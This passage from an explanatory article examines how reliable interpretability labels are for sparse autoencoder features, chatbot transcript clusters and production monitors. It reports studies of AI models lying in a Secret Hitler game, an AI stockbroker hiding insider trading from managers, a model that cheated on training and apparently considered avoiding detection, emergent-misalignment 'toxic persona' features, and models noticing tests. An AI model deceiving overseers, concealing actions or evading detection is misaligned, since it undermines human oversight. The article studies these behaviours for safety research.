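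Suppose features miss 20% of sentences in every language, misses in one language are unrelated to misses in another, and rewording makes no difference. If we keep only the cases where a feature was active in both English and Russian, we remove every English and Russian miss. The miss rates for those languages fall to zero, while the Serbian rate stays at 20%. The selection alone produces a gap of 20 percentage points. Karne therefore treats the absolute size of the gap as an upper bound.

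The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem, because Karne used neither to select features. Miss rates were nearly equal at layer 16, but at layer 53 misses were 1.35 times as frequent in Cyrillic as in Latin. The wording was identical, so the difference must come from how the model handles the script. Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms of language that were rare in the model's training data. That explanation fits the order of the miss rates, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

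Because activity was recorded only at the last token, a feature that was active on the word "mice" in the middle of a sentence but inactive at the end would count as a miss. Differences in word order could therefore contribute to the gap between English and Serbian, though not to the gap between the two scripts.

Some of the misses also happened because the label was wrong. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence at least partly contained the labeled concept in only 58%.

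Two of Karne's published examples show the difference. A feature labeled "mice" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice. The sentence clearly fits the label, so the feature missed a case. Another feature, labeled "emergency preparedness", was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. That sentence hardly fits the label, so the label doesn't explain why the feature was active on the English and Russian versions.

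A better label for the first feature would be "mice, less reliably in Serbian Cyrillic." The second feature needs a different or broader label than "emergency preparedness," rather than a narrower one. A label like "deception" also needs checking in other languages if an auditor has tested it only in English.

### One label for many features

A label can accurately predict when a feature is active without distinguishing it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analyzed a public set of 722 hand-labeled features from Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia 70M. The features had only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 features, and 82% of features shared their label with at least one other.

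McCann measures the resulting ambiguity in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Identifying one of 722 equally likely features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If we know the label and n features share it, we still need log₂ n bits. Averaged over all the features, this gives

remaining ambiguity = (n₁/722) log₂ n₁ + (n₂/722) log₂ n₂ + …

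with one term for each label. "Plural nouns" contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101, or about 0.93 bits. The 129 labels that occur only once contribute nothing, because log₂ 1 is zero. The total is 2.85 bits, so a typical label leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among 2^2.85, or about 7, equally likely features.

A label shared by several features can be true of all of them. McCann accepts this objection, and it limits the importance of the result. The ambiguity matters when someone refers to "the plural-noun feature" or uses the label to choose one feature for an experiment, but not when they only want to know what kind of text activates a feature.

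Labels remain ambiguous even when the two models are considered separately. This matters because McCann can be criticized for pooling both models and many layers, when anyone who looks up a feature already knows where it is. According to McCann, labels provide 61.8% of the information needed to identify a Gemma feature and 80.9% for a Pythia feature. A label therefore narrows the choice to about 10 of roughly 470 features in Gemma and about 3 of roughly 277 in Pythia. These figures are approximate because the paper's counts for the two models add up to slightly more than 722.

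Knowing the layer helps much more. McCann lists how many locations each common label covers, where a location is one type of component in one layer:

| Label | Features | Locations | Average per location |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plural nouns" | 101 | 18 | 5.6 |
| "Plural animate nouns" | 36 | 15 | 2.4 |
| "Promotes singular verbs" | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| "She" | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| "He" | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Pooling therefore inflates the count of 101 features called "plural nouns". A reader who knows the location would have about 6 to choose from on average. But knowing the location doesn't help at all with "she", and 46 of the 106 reused labels occur within a single layer.

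The count is also too low in one respect, because McCann matched exact wording and so treated "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" as different labels. But most of the common labels concern grammar, particularly singular and plural, so these features aren't a representative sample. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more but didn't measure them.

A detection score can't reveal this problem, because it tests each feature separately. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature with its neighbors, meaning the features that are active on the most similar sets of texts. For each neighbor, the researcher finds pairs of texts:

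- Text A activates the feature but not its neighbor.
- Text B activates the neighbor but not the feature.

Given the feature's label, a language model estimates how likely each text is to activate the feature. The discrimination score is the share of pairs in which the model gives text A the higher probability, averaged over the neighbors.

Suppose one feature is active on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbor on plural nouns in stories. Text A is "The equations have two roots" and text B is "The dogs chased the ducks". The label "plural nouns" fits both equally well, so the model will do no better than chance, a score of about 0.5. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", the score should be close to 1. McCann suggests using eight neighbors and four pairs for each, or 32 comparisons per feature, but hasn't tested the method.

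A proposal that takes less work is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems too crude, since it would divide the score of an accurate "plural nouns" label by 101, even though most of the other features with that label are in different places.

Narrower labels could resolve many of these cases. In their notes, the original researchers described some of the "plural nouns" features as active in algebra or scientific writing, but they left this out of the short labels. If several features respond to the same text in different layers, more detail about the text won't distinguish them, but adding the layer to the label would.

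### Features that are easier to describe by their effects

Features that are active on similar text can also have different effects on what the model writes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that was active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but made the model more likely to write about war. Together, the input and output suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A narrower description of the input, such as "competition between banks", would still omit the feature's effect on the output.

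The researchers wrote labels from a feature's output in two ways. One uses only the model's weights. If v is the feature's direction and W is the table of weights that turns the model's final activity into a score for every possible next token, then

token scores = W × LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before this step. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores. The other method raises the feature's activity while the model processes 32 random texts and records which tokens' scores change the most. In both cases, an explainer then writes a label for the resulting list of tokens.

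To test a label against the feature's effects, the researchers generated three sets of text, one by raising the feature and two by raising random features. A language model then had to choose the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the results for the same Llama 3.1 features as before:

| Evidence behind the label | Passed the input test | Passed the output test |
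|---|---|---|
| Strongest activating examples | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| Tokens promoted according to the weights | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| Tokens that changed when the feature was raised | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| All three, given to one explainer | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| Three separate labels joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

Labels based on output were much worse at predicting activating text. Their advantage on the output test was small here, and one of the two methods had none. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report larger differences for some other features and say the output test is fairly noisy. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best result on each test, but even the best labels failed the output test about 45% of the time.

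The researchers also compared input and output labels for 100 features from Gemma 2, using labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made more sense together, and for another 23%, the output label named a broader concept. For the remaining 13%, the two labels had no clear connection. Labels based only on activating examples would therefore have left out something about most of these features.

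Output labels can also be useful when a collection contains no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as "dead", meaning that no text in its collection activated them. They used each feature's output labels and promoted tokens to write about 1,600 prompts for it. Among features from the residual stream, which carries information between layers, 62% activated on at least one of their prompts. Among features from components called MLPs, 9% did.

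This is good evidence that Neuronpedia's text was too limited to show what these features respond to. It is weaker evidence for the output labels, because a single success in 1,600 attempts was enough. Most features that became active did so on a prompt containing only a start marker and one other token.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that the better kind of label can depend on the layer. They used the model's weights to check whether each feature was connected to a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust" and "distrust". In Llama-3.1-8B, many early-layer features had a coherent group on the input side, but almost none had one on the output side. In the last layer, more than half had a coherent group on the output side, and almost none had one on the input side. The exact shares depend on the researchers' cutoffs, but the general pattern held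 when they varied them.

They also switched off features with coherent output groups in Llama and Gemma-2-9B, and measured how much the score of each feature's most strongly promoted token changed. They paired each feature with a comparable one that had no coherent group. Across layers, the feature with the coherent group showed the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs. For these features, a label naming the promoted tokens describes a real effect on the model.

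If a label omits a feature's effect on the model's output, it needs a second part, as in "business competition; promotes words about war", rather than a narrower description of the input. This format won't suit every feature, because on average across layers, only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models that Liu and Deng studied had a coherent output group. Some features may instead influence which earlier words the model uses when it processes a later one, and even a very specific topic or list of words can't describe that influence.

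## How do labels change the conclusions drawn about a model?

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether a refund has gone through, and the chatbot answers that it has. An analyst finds that a feature labeled "deception" was active inside the model during the answer, and reports that the model was deceiving the customer.

Most labels describe the texts that activate a feature, so the label "deception" may only mean that the text concerns deception. The same feature might be active when the model summarizes a crime novel, explains how phishing works or reads a complaint from a customer who feels cheated. If an analyst concludes that the model is deceiving someone because the feature's activation is above zero, the analyst is assuming that the model's own deception activated it.

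An analyst who concludes that the model was honest because the feature is inactive makes another assumption, that the feature responds whenever the model deceives. That assumption is at least as doubtful, because features can miss text that fits their labels, sometimes just because the text is in another language or script.

### Features that stayed inactive while models lied

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for such misses with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden loyalties. The prompt made the model the secret leader of the Fascists and gave it an invented history of five rounds. In the sixth round, other players asked the model whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The leader wins immediately if elected president, so a false answer could help the model win. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

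The researchers then ran a shortened game on Google's Gemma 2 and examined features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. They had found the features by searching labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation":

| Feature | Label | Activity during most of the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Inactive |
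| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Inactive |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Active |

The inactive features could have had the wrong labels. They could also be narrower than their labels suggest, responding to descriptions of deception, for example, but not to a model's own lies. Or the labels could be right about ordinary lying but not cover lying in this game. The prompt included the instruction to "play this game ruthlessly to win", so a false answer may be more like a bluff in poker than an attempt to mislead a user.

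These explanations predict different results for a feature labeled "deception and betrayal":

| Explanation | A story about a betrayal | The model lies to a real user | The model lies in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Narrow feature | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Different kind of lying | Active | Active | Inactive |

The game alone provides only the last column. DeLeeuw and colleagues also checked selected transcripts from another study, in which an AI stockbroker hides its insider trading from its managers. The deception features were mostly inactive there too, which is some evidence against the idea that the features miss only lies told in games. This evidence is limited because Gemma was reading another model's lies rather than telling its own. The explanation may also vary by feature. For example, "Misinformation in news contexts"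 is a narrow label, so there is no reason to expect that feature to respond to a speech in a party game.

The paper doesn't report how often each feature was active. An appendix describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", which seems to contradict the main result unless the phrase refers to the keyword search. The finding is best treated as a warning from a small pilot.

The feature that did respond, "secrecy in interactions", may not detect lying either. The prompt is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, so the feature might be just as active when a player answers honestly. Comparing lying players with honest ones would show whether the feature responds to the lie or to the setting. DeLeeuw and colleagues list additional control conditions as future work.

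### Changing the features didn't stop the lies

The researchers next tried to prevent lying by steering Llama 3.3 70B, using features and labels from the interpretability company Goodfire. They replaced the Fascists and Liberals with slugs and snails to avoid political associations, and adjusted more than 100 features, many with labels related to deception. The model kept lying by claiming to be a snail. Adjusting the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to its lowest or highest setting did not prevent the lie.

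The researchers could stop the model from mentioning bananas by adjusting a feature labeled "bananas and banana-related concepts", so this wasn't simply a failure of the steering tool. But a topic is easier to remove than a strategy, since the model can lie about its role without using any particular word.

There were three exceptions, and the labels would have been a poor guide to them:

- Suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lying, but it also made the model's answers much less coherent.
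- Raising "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that resembled public apologies.
- Raising "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't have. No other feature did this, although many had labels about deceiving people rather than being deceived.

In a separate experiment on insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored labels and looked for features whose average activity differed most between responses in which the model made the illegal trade and those in which it refused. The features they found in a smaller Llama model had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data", so searching the labels for "deception" would have missed them. But making the trade isn't the same as lying about it, and the features may partly reflect differences in wording among the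 149 prompts.

### Features that changed whether a model kept a secret

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) had much more success with steering in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. They used transcoders for the small model Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a model component's output from its input, which lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence features in later ones.

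The researchers used 100 prompts, each of which gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if it didn't reveal the word. They traced connections from words such as "hidden" to features with related labels, steered those features, and kept the ones that flipped the model's answer. Their list has 112 "deception features", but four entries are repeats. One feature appears as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality".

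They then steered the ten features that occurred in the most prompts:

| Change | Secrets the model had kept that it now revealed | Secrets the model had revealed that it now kept |
|---|---|---|
| Features lowered | 100% | 0% |
| Features raised | 50% | 21% |

Lowering the features had a strong and consistent effect, but raising them did not. Raising them made the model keep some secrets it had previously revealed, but also reveal half of the secrets it had previously kept. The 21% could include broken answers, since any answer without the secret word counted as deceptive.

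The steering was also stronger than "lowering" suggests. If a feature's normal activity was x, the researchers changed it to

x − 5x = −4x

A feature like this is normally zero or positive, so −4x pushes the model in the opposite direction. The result shows that the model's answer is sensitive to these directions, but not that the model would reveal the word if the features were only switched off.

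The study's controls were 100 random groups of ten features, all from the same list of deception features. Comparing against these controls can show that some features on the list have more influence than others, but not that features with deception labels have more influence than features with unrelated labels, such as "bananas". Many of the control features may also have been inactive on the test prompts. Steering multiplied a feature's activation, so it would have had no effect on features whose activation was zero.

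A second comparison partly avoids that problem, because all its features came from the ten most common. Lowering "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" together made the model reveal every secret it had kept, compared with an average of 45.8% when lowering each of the 28 pairs of the other eight features. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but ranking one pair against only 28 control pairs can't give a p-value below 1/29, or about 0.03.

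These results conflict with *The Secret Agenda* less than they seem to, because the two studies selected features differently. DeLeeuw and colleagues chose features by their labels, while Lim and colleagues also required each feature to change an answer. We don't know how many secrecy features Lim and colleagues tried and rejected, so we can't say how well a label predicts an effect.

The two studies also use "deception" for different behaviors. Lim and colleagues' model was following an instruction to keep a secret, and it could do that by openly refusing to answer. Only two of the 112 labels mention deception. Nearly all the others concern secrets, hiding, privacy or negation, and they describe the task well. In both studies, features labeled for secrecy were involved when a model had something to hide. Calling them "deception features" implies that the models were deceiving someone, which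 the labels don't support.

### Are models role-playing when they deny being conscious?

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, base a much larger conclusion on features with similar labels. They asked models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding the result back into the process. Afterward, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually described some kind of experience, and the researchers wanted to know whether these reports were role-play.

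They steered features of Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In each trial, they lowered or raised two to four of them together and asked the model whether it was conscious:

| Test | Features lowered | Features raised |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to be conscious after focusing on its own focus | 96% | 16% |
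| Reported experience after any of three other prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Gave truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 44% | 20% |

Berg and colleagues argue that if the models' claims of consciousness were role-play, raising the role-play and deception features should have produced more such claims, but it produced fewer. They suggest that the models may instead be role-playing when they deny having experiences. They don't conclude that the models are conscious.

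This argument depends on the labels correctly describing what the features do when raised. If the same features had been labeled "statements about being a machine", the numbers in the first row would be unsurprising, and nobody would infer from them that the denials were insincere. Readers would expect raising the features to make the model say that it was a machine, and lowering them to make it say so less often.

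The label "instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature" fits the results especially badly. If raising this feature made the model follow such instructions, the model should have hidden that it was artificial. Instead, it became more likely to deny being conscious, and typical denials from raised features included "I am a machine processing language". The label may accurately describe text that activates the feature but not the feature's effect on the output.

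Another of the features is labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", as is the feature that failed to stop Llama from lying about being a snail. Both teams used Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks and steering strengths differed, so the feature could still affect honesty in some situations. But the failure weakens the assumption that lowering the feature makes the model sincere.

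The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence that the features are related to honesty, because it comes from an unrelated task. But it only compares lowering the features with raising them, so it can't show whether lowering them made the model more truthful than usual. Raising them might just have damaged the model's answers. A model can also get these questions wrong without being deceptive, because it has learned a misconception.

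Berg and colleagues ran controls for some other explanations. The features had no effect on claims of experience after prompts about Roman history or the concept of consciousness, so steering alone wasn't enough to produce those claims. Lowering the features also didn't make the model produce violent or sexual content, which is evidence against lowering them switching off safety training in general. But these controls all used the same features with different prompts. Steering random features, or features with unrelated labels, would test whether the deception labels matter.

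In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) criticizes the conclusion on other grounds. A model could describe experiences by imitating human writing without internally representing this as a performance. Its deception and role-play features would then not be expected to respond, even though the description wasn't evidence of experience. Berg and colleagues list this possibility among their limitations, and Šekrst thinks it is what happens. It would explain how a model could falsely claim experience while its role-play features were inactive, but not why steering those features changed the model's answer so much.

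Šekrst also traced where denials come from in OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close match for the model's original training text, but well over 2,000 times per billion in the example conversations used to turn it into an assistant. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly.

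Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations. The denials may not be deceptive, since a model can repeat a sentence it learned in training without concealing anything. But the OLMo model had about one billion parameters, compared with Llama's 70 billion, so Llama's denials may have a different origin.

### The "toxic persona" feature

A name can have much better support when researchers choose it after finding out what the feature does. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a surprising effect in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers searched for features that could produce this behavior in the original model when raised. Feature 10 had the strongest effect, and they then looked for a name that fitted several kinds of evidence:

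- In the model's training text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.
- Among prompts designed to bypass safety training, it was most active on those that tried to give the assistant a different character.
- When the researchers raised the feature, they could read the resulting answers to see what it contributed.

The researchers named the feature "toxic persona". Both the text that activates the feature and the behavior it causes support the word "toxic". "Persona" is more of an interpretation. They chose it because the feature was consistently related to distinct characters, which suggested that it represented a character with several traits rather than toxicity alone. A feature for hostile dialogue might produce some of the same evidence, since hostile dialogue usually has a speaker.

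*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a later study of four models with public weights, supports the broader account. Raising single features caused harmful behavior in up to 62% of answers from previously well-behaved models, and steering could also return badly behaved models almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

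This justifies saying that these features can cause misaligned behavior, but not that a model is "in its toxic persona" whenever feature 10 is active, because the feature is also active when the model reads a villain's lines. The causal evidence comes from raising the feature artificially, often to levels that ordinary conversations may not reach.

### Counting transcripts by label

Cluster labels can lead to mistaken conclusions even when nobody makes a claim about the model's internal activity. Suppose an analyst clusters 50,000 transcripts, and 1,000 fall into a cluster labeled "denies its error". The analyst then reports that the model denies its errors in 2% of conversations.

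To check this, people read transcripts without knowing which cluster each one came from. They find the behavior in 60% of the cluster and 1% of everything else:

| | Transcripts | The model denies its error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Outside it | 49,000 | 490 | 1% |
| Total | 50,000 | 1,090 | 2.18% |

The reported 2% is close to the true rate of 2.18%, but only because two large errors nearly cancel out. The cluster includes 400 transcripts without the behavior (40% of its members) and leaves out 490 that have it (45% of all cases).

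The analyst may not be as lucky when comparing models. Suppose a newer model also produces 50,000 transcripts, but only 500 fall into the cluster, half as many as before. The model still denies its errors in 60% of the cluster, or 300 transcripts, but the behavior has risen to 1.6% of the other 49,500, or 792 transcripts. The total is 1,092, almost the same as before. The newer model therefore denies its errors about as often as the older one, even though the smaller cluster makes it look much improved.

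If the original cluster consisted mainly of conversations about programming, a developer might stop the model from denying its errors there while the behavior spread to conversations about medicine or law. Someone who read only that cluster to find out why the model does this would also be misled, because they would mostly see conversations with programmers.

The rate outside the cluster strongly affects the overall rate and is hard to measure precisely. If readers check 500 random transcripts from outside and find 5 cases, the best estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Even if the count inside the cluster is exact, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 3.5%. Analysts therefore need to do most of their reading outside the cluster, even though the label gives them no reason to look there.

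### Text descriptions in production monitors

Some researchers now skip naming features and have a language model describe a model's activity directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. One reason is that newer models can reason more without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey cautions that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

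Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one of these tools. One language model turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as

share explained = 1 − (rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average)

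The researchers' tools score 0.6 to 0.8, but this score doesn't directly measure whether the text is true, or even whether it makes sense to a person. The two models can score well by sharing a code that people can't read. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, and they penalize large changes in how the describing model writes.

The Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a tool can score well on reconstruction even when its statements are implausible. Its experiments on Qwen2.5-7B replaced the initial summaries with implausible ones. After training, 99.3% of the tool's statements were implausible, yet it rebuilt the activations nearly as accurately as a tool that had started with plausible summaries.

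Even the ordinary version gets details wrong. Given a text about a dynasty, it might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred across the descriptions of several neighboring tokens. They therefore look for repeated themes and check important conclusions by other means. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in their original language.

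Other conclusions are harder to check. The descriptions sometimes indicate that a model suspects it is being tested, even though it hasn't written this. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, so the researchers checked indirectly. They found that such descriptions were more common for test transcripts than for real conversations, and rarer when the tests were more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something about tests, but a model could represent a text as artificial without that affecting its behavior.

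The wording of a conclusion can hide the gap between the evidence and the claim. Anthropic's research summary, *natural language autoencoders*, reports that the tool "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection" after Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. The direct evidence is that another model produced text about avoiding detection when given Claude's activations. Anthropic's statement may be true, but it assumes that the text correctly describes Claude's reasoning and not just the subject of the transcript.

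How much a wrong description matters depends on how people use it. A monitor can be useful even if its descriptions are partly wrong, as long as it flags conversations that deserve a closer look. But descriptions have to be true when people use them to explain why a model misbehaved. Lindsey says that Anthropic also investigates such causes and explains them to the public, and that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

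## How can a label be tested before anyone relies on it?

Researchers can test a label before anyone uses it to count conversations or explain a model's behavior. People can match labels to texts without knowing which clusters the texts came from, or a language model can use the labels to sort new texts. Researchers can also add groups with known names to the data and check whether the labels match, or change a text or a model and check whether the cluster or feature responds as they would expect from its label.

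Few researchers test labels in a consistent way. *Beyond standardization* (Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 789 studies that used topic models, such as LDA, and found no standard way of validating the results and no movement toward one. The review covered only studies that mention validity, so practice elsewhere is probably no better.

### Matching labels to texts

Blind matching began as a test of topics that had no names yet. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced word intrusion, in which a person sees several words that are common in one topic and an intruder from another. *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) uses five words, such as "tax, payment, gun, spending, debt", where the intruder is "gun". Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If people can reliably find the intruder, the other words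 probably have something recognizable in common.

Chang and colleagues found that topic models that predicted new text better sometimes had less meaningful topics, so a good statistical fit can't replace this kind of check.

The same test works for features. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people had to find the intruder among texts that activated a feature. They succeeded 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the texts were those that activated the feature most strongly. Guessing would again succeed 20% of the time. The test needs no label, so a label's wording can't affect the score, but the test also can't show whether a label is right.

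Ying and colleagues extended the idea to labels. They fitted a 100-topic model to Facebook posts by US senators, then chose ten topics about domestic policy and ten about foreign affairs and the military. Team members wrote careful labels after reading 50 posts and the typical words for each topic. Research assistants wrote cursory labels from the words alone. For one topic, the careful label was "Student Loan/Debt" and the cursory one was "Economy".

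Online workers then read posts about domestic policy. In one task, they chose the best of four labels. In the other, they saw labels for the post's three most probable topics plus one intruder, and had to find the intruder. Guessing would score 25% on both:

| Task | Wrong options or intruder | Careful labels | Cursory labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best label | Other domestic topics | 78.8% | 71.7% |
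| Choose the best label | Foreign or military topics | 96.4% | 91.8% |
| Find the intruder | Another domestic topic | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Find the intruder | A foreign or military topic | 92.8% | 93.9% |

Workers did much better with the careful labels when the intruder was a domestic topic, but no better when it was a foreign or military one. Someone who ran only the second, easier version would conclude that "Economy" was as good a label as "Student Loan/Debt". A test should therefore draw its intruders from similar clusters.

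Choosing the best label is the more suitable task for transcripts sorted by k-means, because each transcript belongs to only one cluster. Ying and colleagues paid only $20 to $60 for 500 judgments. Repeating the same tasks gave nearly the same results.

Their test treats the algorithm's answer as correct, so a wrong choice could mean that the label is bad or that the algorithm put the post in the wrong topic. A label can also pass just by fitting better than the alternatives offered. "Complaints to businesses" would clearly fit most of the invented complaint cluster better than "Recipes", even though it leaves out the landlord and the drumming neighbor. Ying and colleagues advise against a fixed pass mark because some material is harder to sort. Their own scores may be higher than usual, since they chose topics for which team members had independently written similar labels.

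Blinding matters because seeing a label can make a reader more generous. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes an unblinded check of 12 clusters of words in context. The researchers judged whether 30 random members of each cluster matched its label, and in seven clusters more than 90% did. The random sampling was sound, but the researchers could see the label, and the check included no examples from outside the cluster that they should have rejected. In the cluster labeled months and seasons, the members that didn't match included years and the word "date". A reader who hadn't seen the label might have called the whole cluster "dates and times", which would fit those members too.

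### Sorting new texts by label alone

A stricter test gives a judge every label at once. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, named 64 clusters to compare the subjects of written text with those of recorded speech. For each cluster, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the texts nearest the center, and texts from neighboring clusters as negative examples. Claude wrote a title, a description, and rules for what to include and exclude. Claude was also the judge. Given a held-out text and all 64 titles and descriptions, it had to choose one cluster, and it picked the correct one 56% of the time.

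Random guessing would succeed 1.6% of the time (1 in 64), but even vague labels could beat that. If the labels conveyed only which of eight broad subjects a cluster belonged to, with eight clusters in each, the judge would still be right 12.5% of the time. A score of 56% shows that the labels conveyed much more than the broad subject.

Nor does it mean that 44% of the labels are wrong. K-means often splits one subject into several clusters, such as the "Idiot accusations" and "Stupidity mockery" that Singh and colleagues found. Suppose that 40 of the 64 clusters form 20 pairs like this, and that all clusters are the same size. A judge who always recognizes the right pair, but has to guess between its two clusters, would score

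(24 + 40 × 0.5) / 64 ≈ 69%

Every label could be true and the judge could understand all of them perfectly, but the score still couldn't rise above 69%.

Counting how often the judge confuses each pair of clusters would show how much this matters. If most mistakes fall within a few pairs, the analyst can merge those clusters or rewrite their labels. The next test needs new texts, because merging pairs the judge confused automatically raises the score on the old ones.

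Giving the judge better instructions might also help. The published prompt includes titles and descriptions but not the inclusion and exclusion rules. Claude wrote those rules with access to examples from neighboring clusters, so they were probably the best guide to telling similar clusters apart.

Accurate sorting is also weak evidence about why the algorithm grouped the members. The label "Siding with the user in a dispute" would help a judge who reads full transcripts recognize members of the complaint cluster, even though the algorithm grouped them without using the chatbot's replies.

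When many labels are tested, some can pass by chance, so the testing also has to account for that. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model before and after a change. The method clusters prompts, gives the same prompts to both versions, and writes one hypothesis per cluster about how the answers differ. It then tests whether each hypothesis helps tell the two versions' answers apart, while controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hypotheses among those that pass.

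Suppose 20 of 200 hypotheses are true and all 20 pass. If each false one has a 5% chance of passing, about 9 of the other 180 will also pass by luck. Nearly a third of the 29 accepted hypotheses would be false.

### Recovering planted topics

Researchers can test labels on data they create themselves, because they know the right answers in advance. Tamkin and colleagues tested Anthropic's tool Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. They chose 20 broad categories, such as "financial planning and investment". Claude then came up with narrower topics within each category, wrote user requests of varying length and tone for each topic, and continued the conversations as if the requests were real.

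Clio summarized and clustered these conversations without access to their categories. The researchers then gave it the 20 correct category names, and it assigned each cluster to the best fit. This put 94% of conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

This is good evidence that the clusters kept different subjects apart, but it doesn't show that Clio would have named them correctly. A vague label can also pass the test. If Clio had named a cluster about stock indexes "Questions about money", it could still have assigned the cluster to "financial planning and investment".

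Tamkin and colleagues also had Clio create the broad categories itself, but they assessed those results only by inspection. Most of the categories were sensible. However, Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a category named "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". That name fits the questions, but a reader could hardly tell from it what they are about.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing. The researchers suggest that Claude's tendency to avoid these subjects worsened both the artificial conversations and Clio's analysis of them. Some of the 18 categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, also overlapped.

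Real behaviors are probably harder to recover than planted topics. The researchers chose mostly distinct categories, and Claude wrote each conversation to fit one of them. Because Clio also used Claude models to summarize the conversations, the wording may have been unusually easy for them to interpret. A topic also tends to run through a whole conversation, while a chatbot might deny an error in a single sentence. The summarizing model would have to detect that sentence and identify the error to recognize the denial.

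Researchers could test a label more directly by writing two versions of each conversation that differ only in whether the chatbot sides with the user, then checking whether the two versions are assigned to different clusters.

### What Anthropic added for outside researchers

In 2026, Anthropic used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to run studies for research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the additional checks. Each group first tried its questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and could revise them after seeing the results. Anthropic then ran the final questions on about 250,000 Claude conversations per group and reviewed every cluster before sharing it. It removed all results for one Oxford question because staff strongly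 suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

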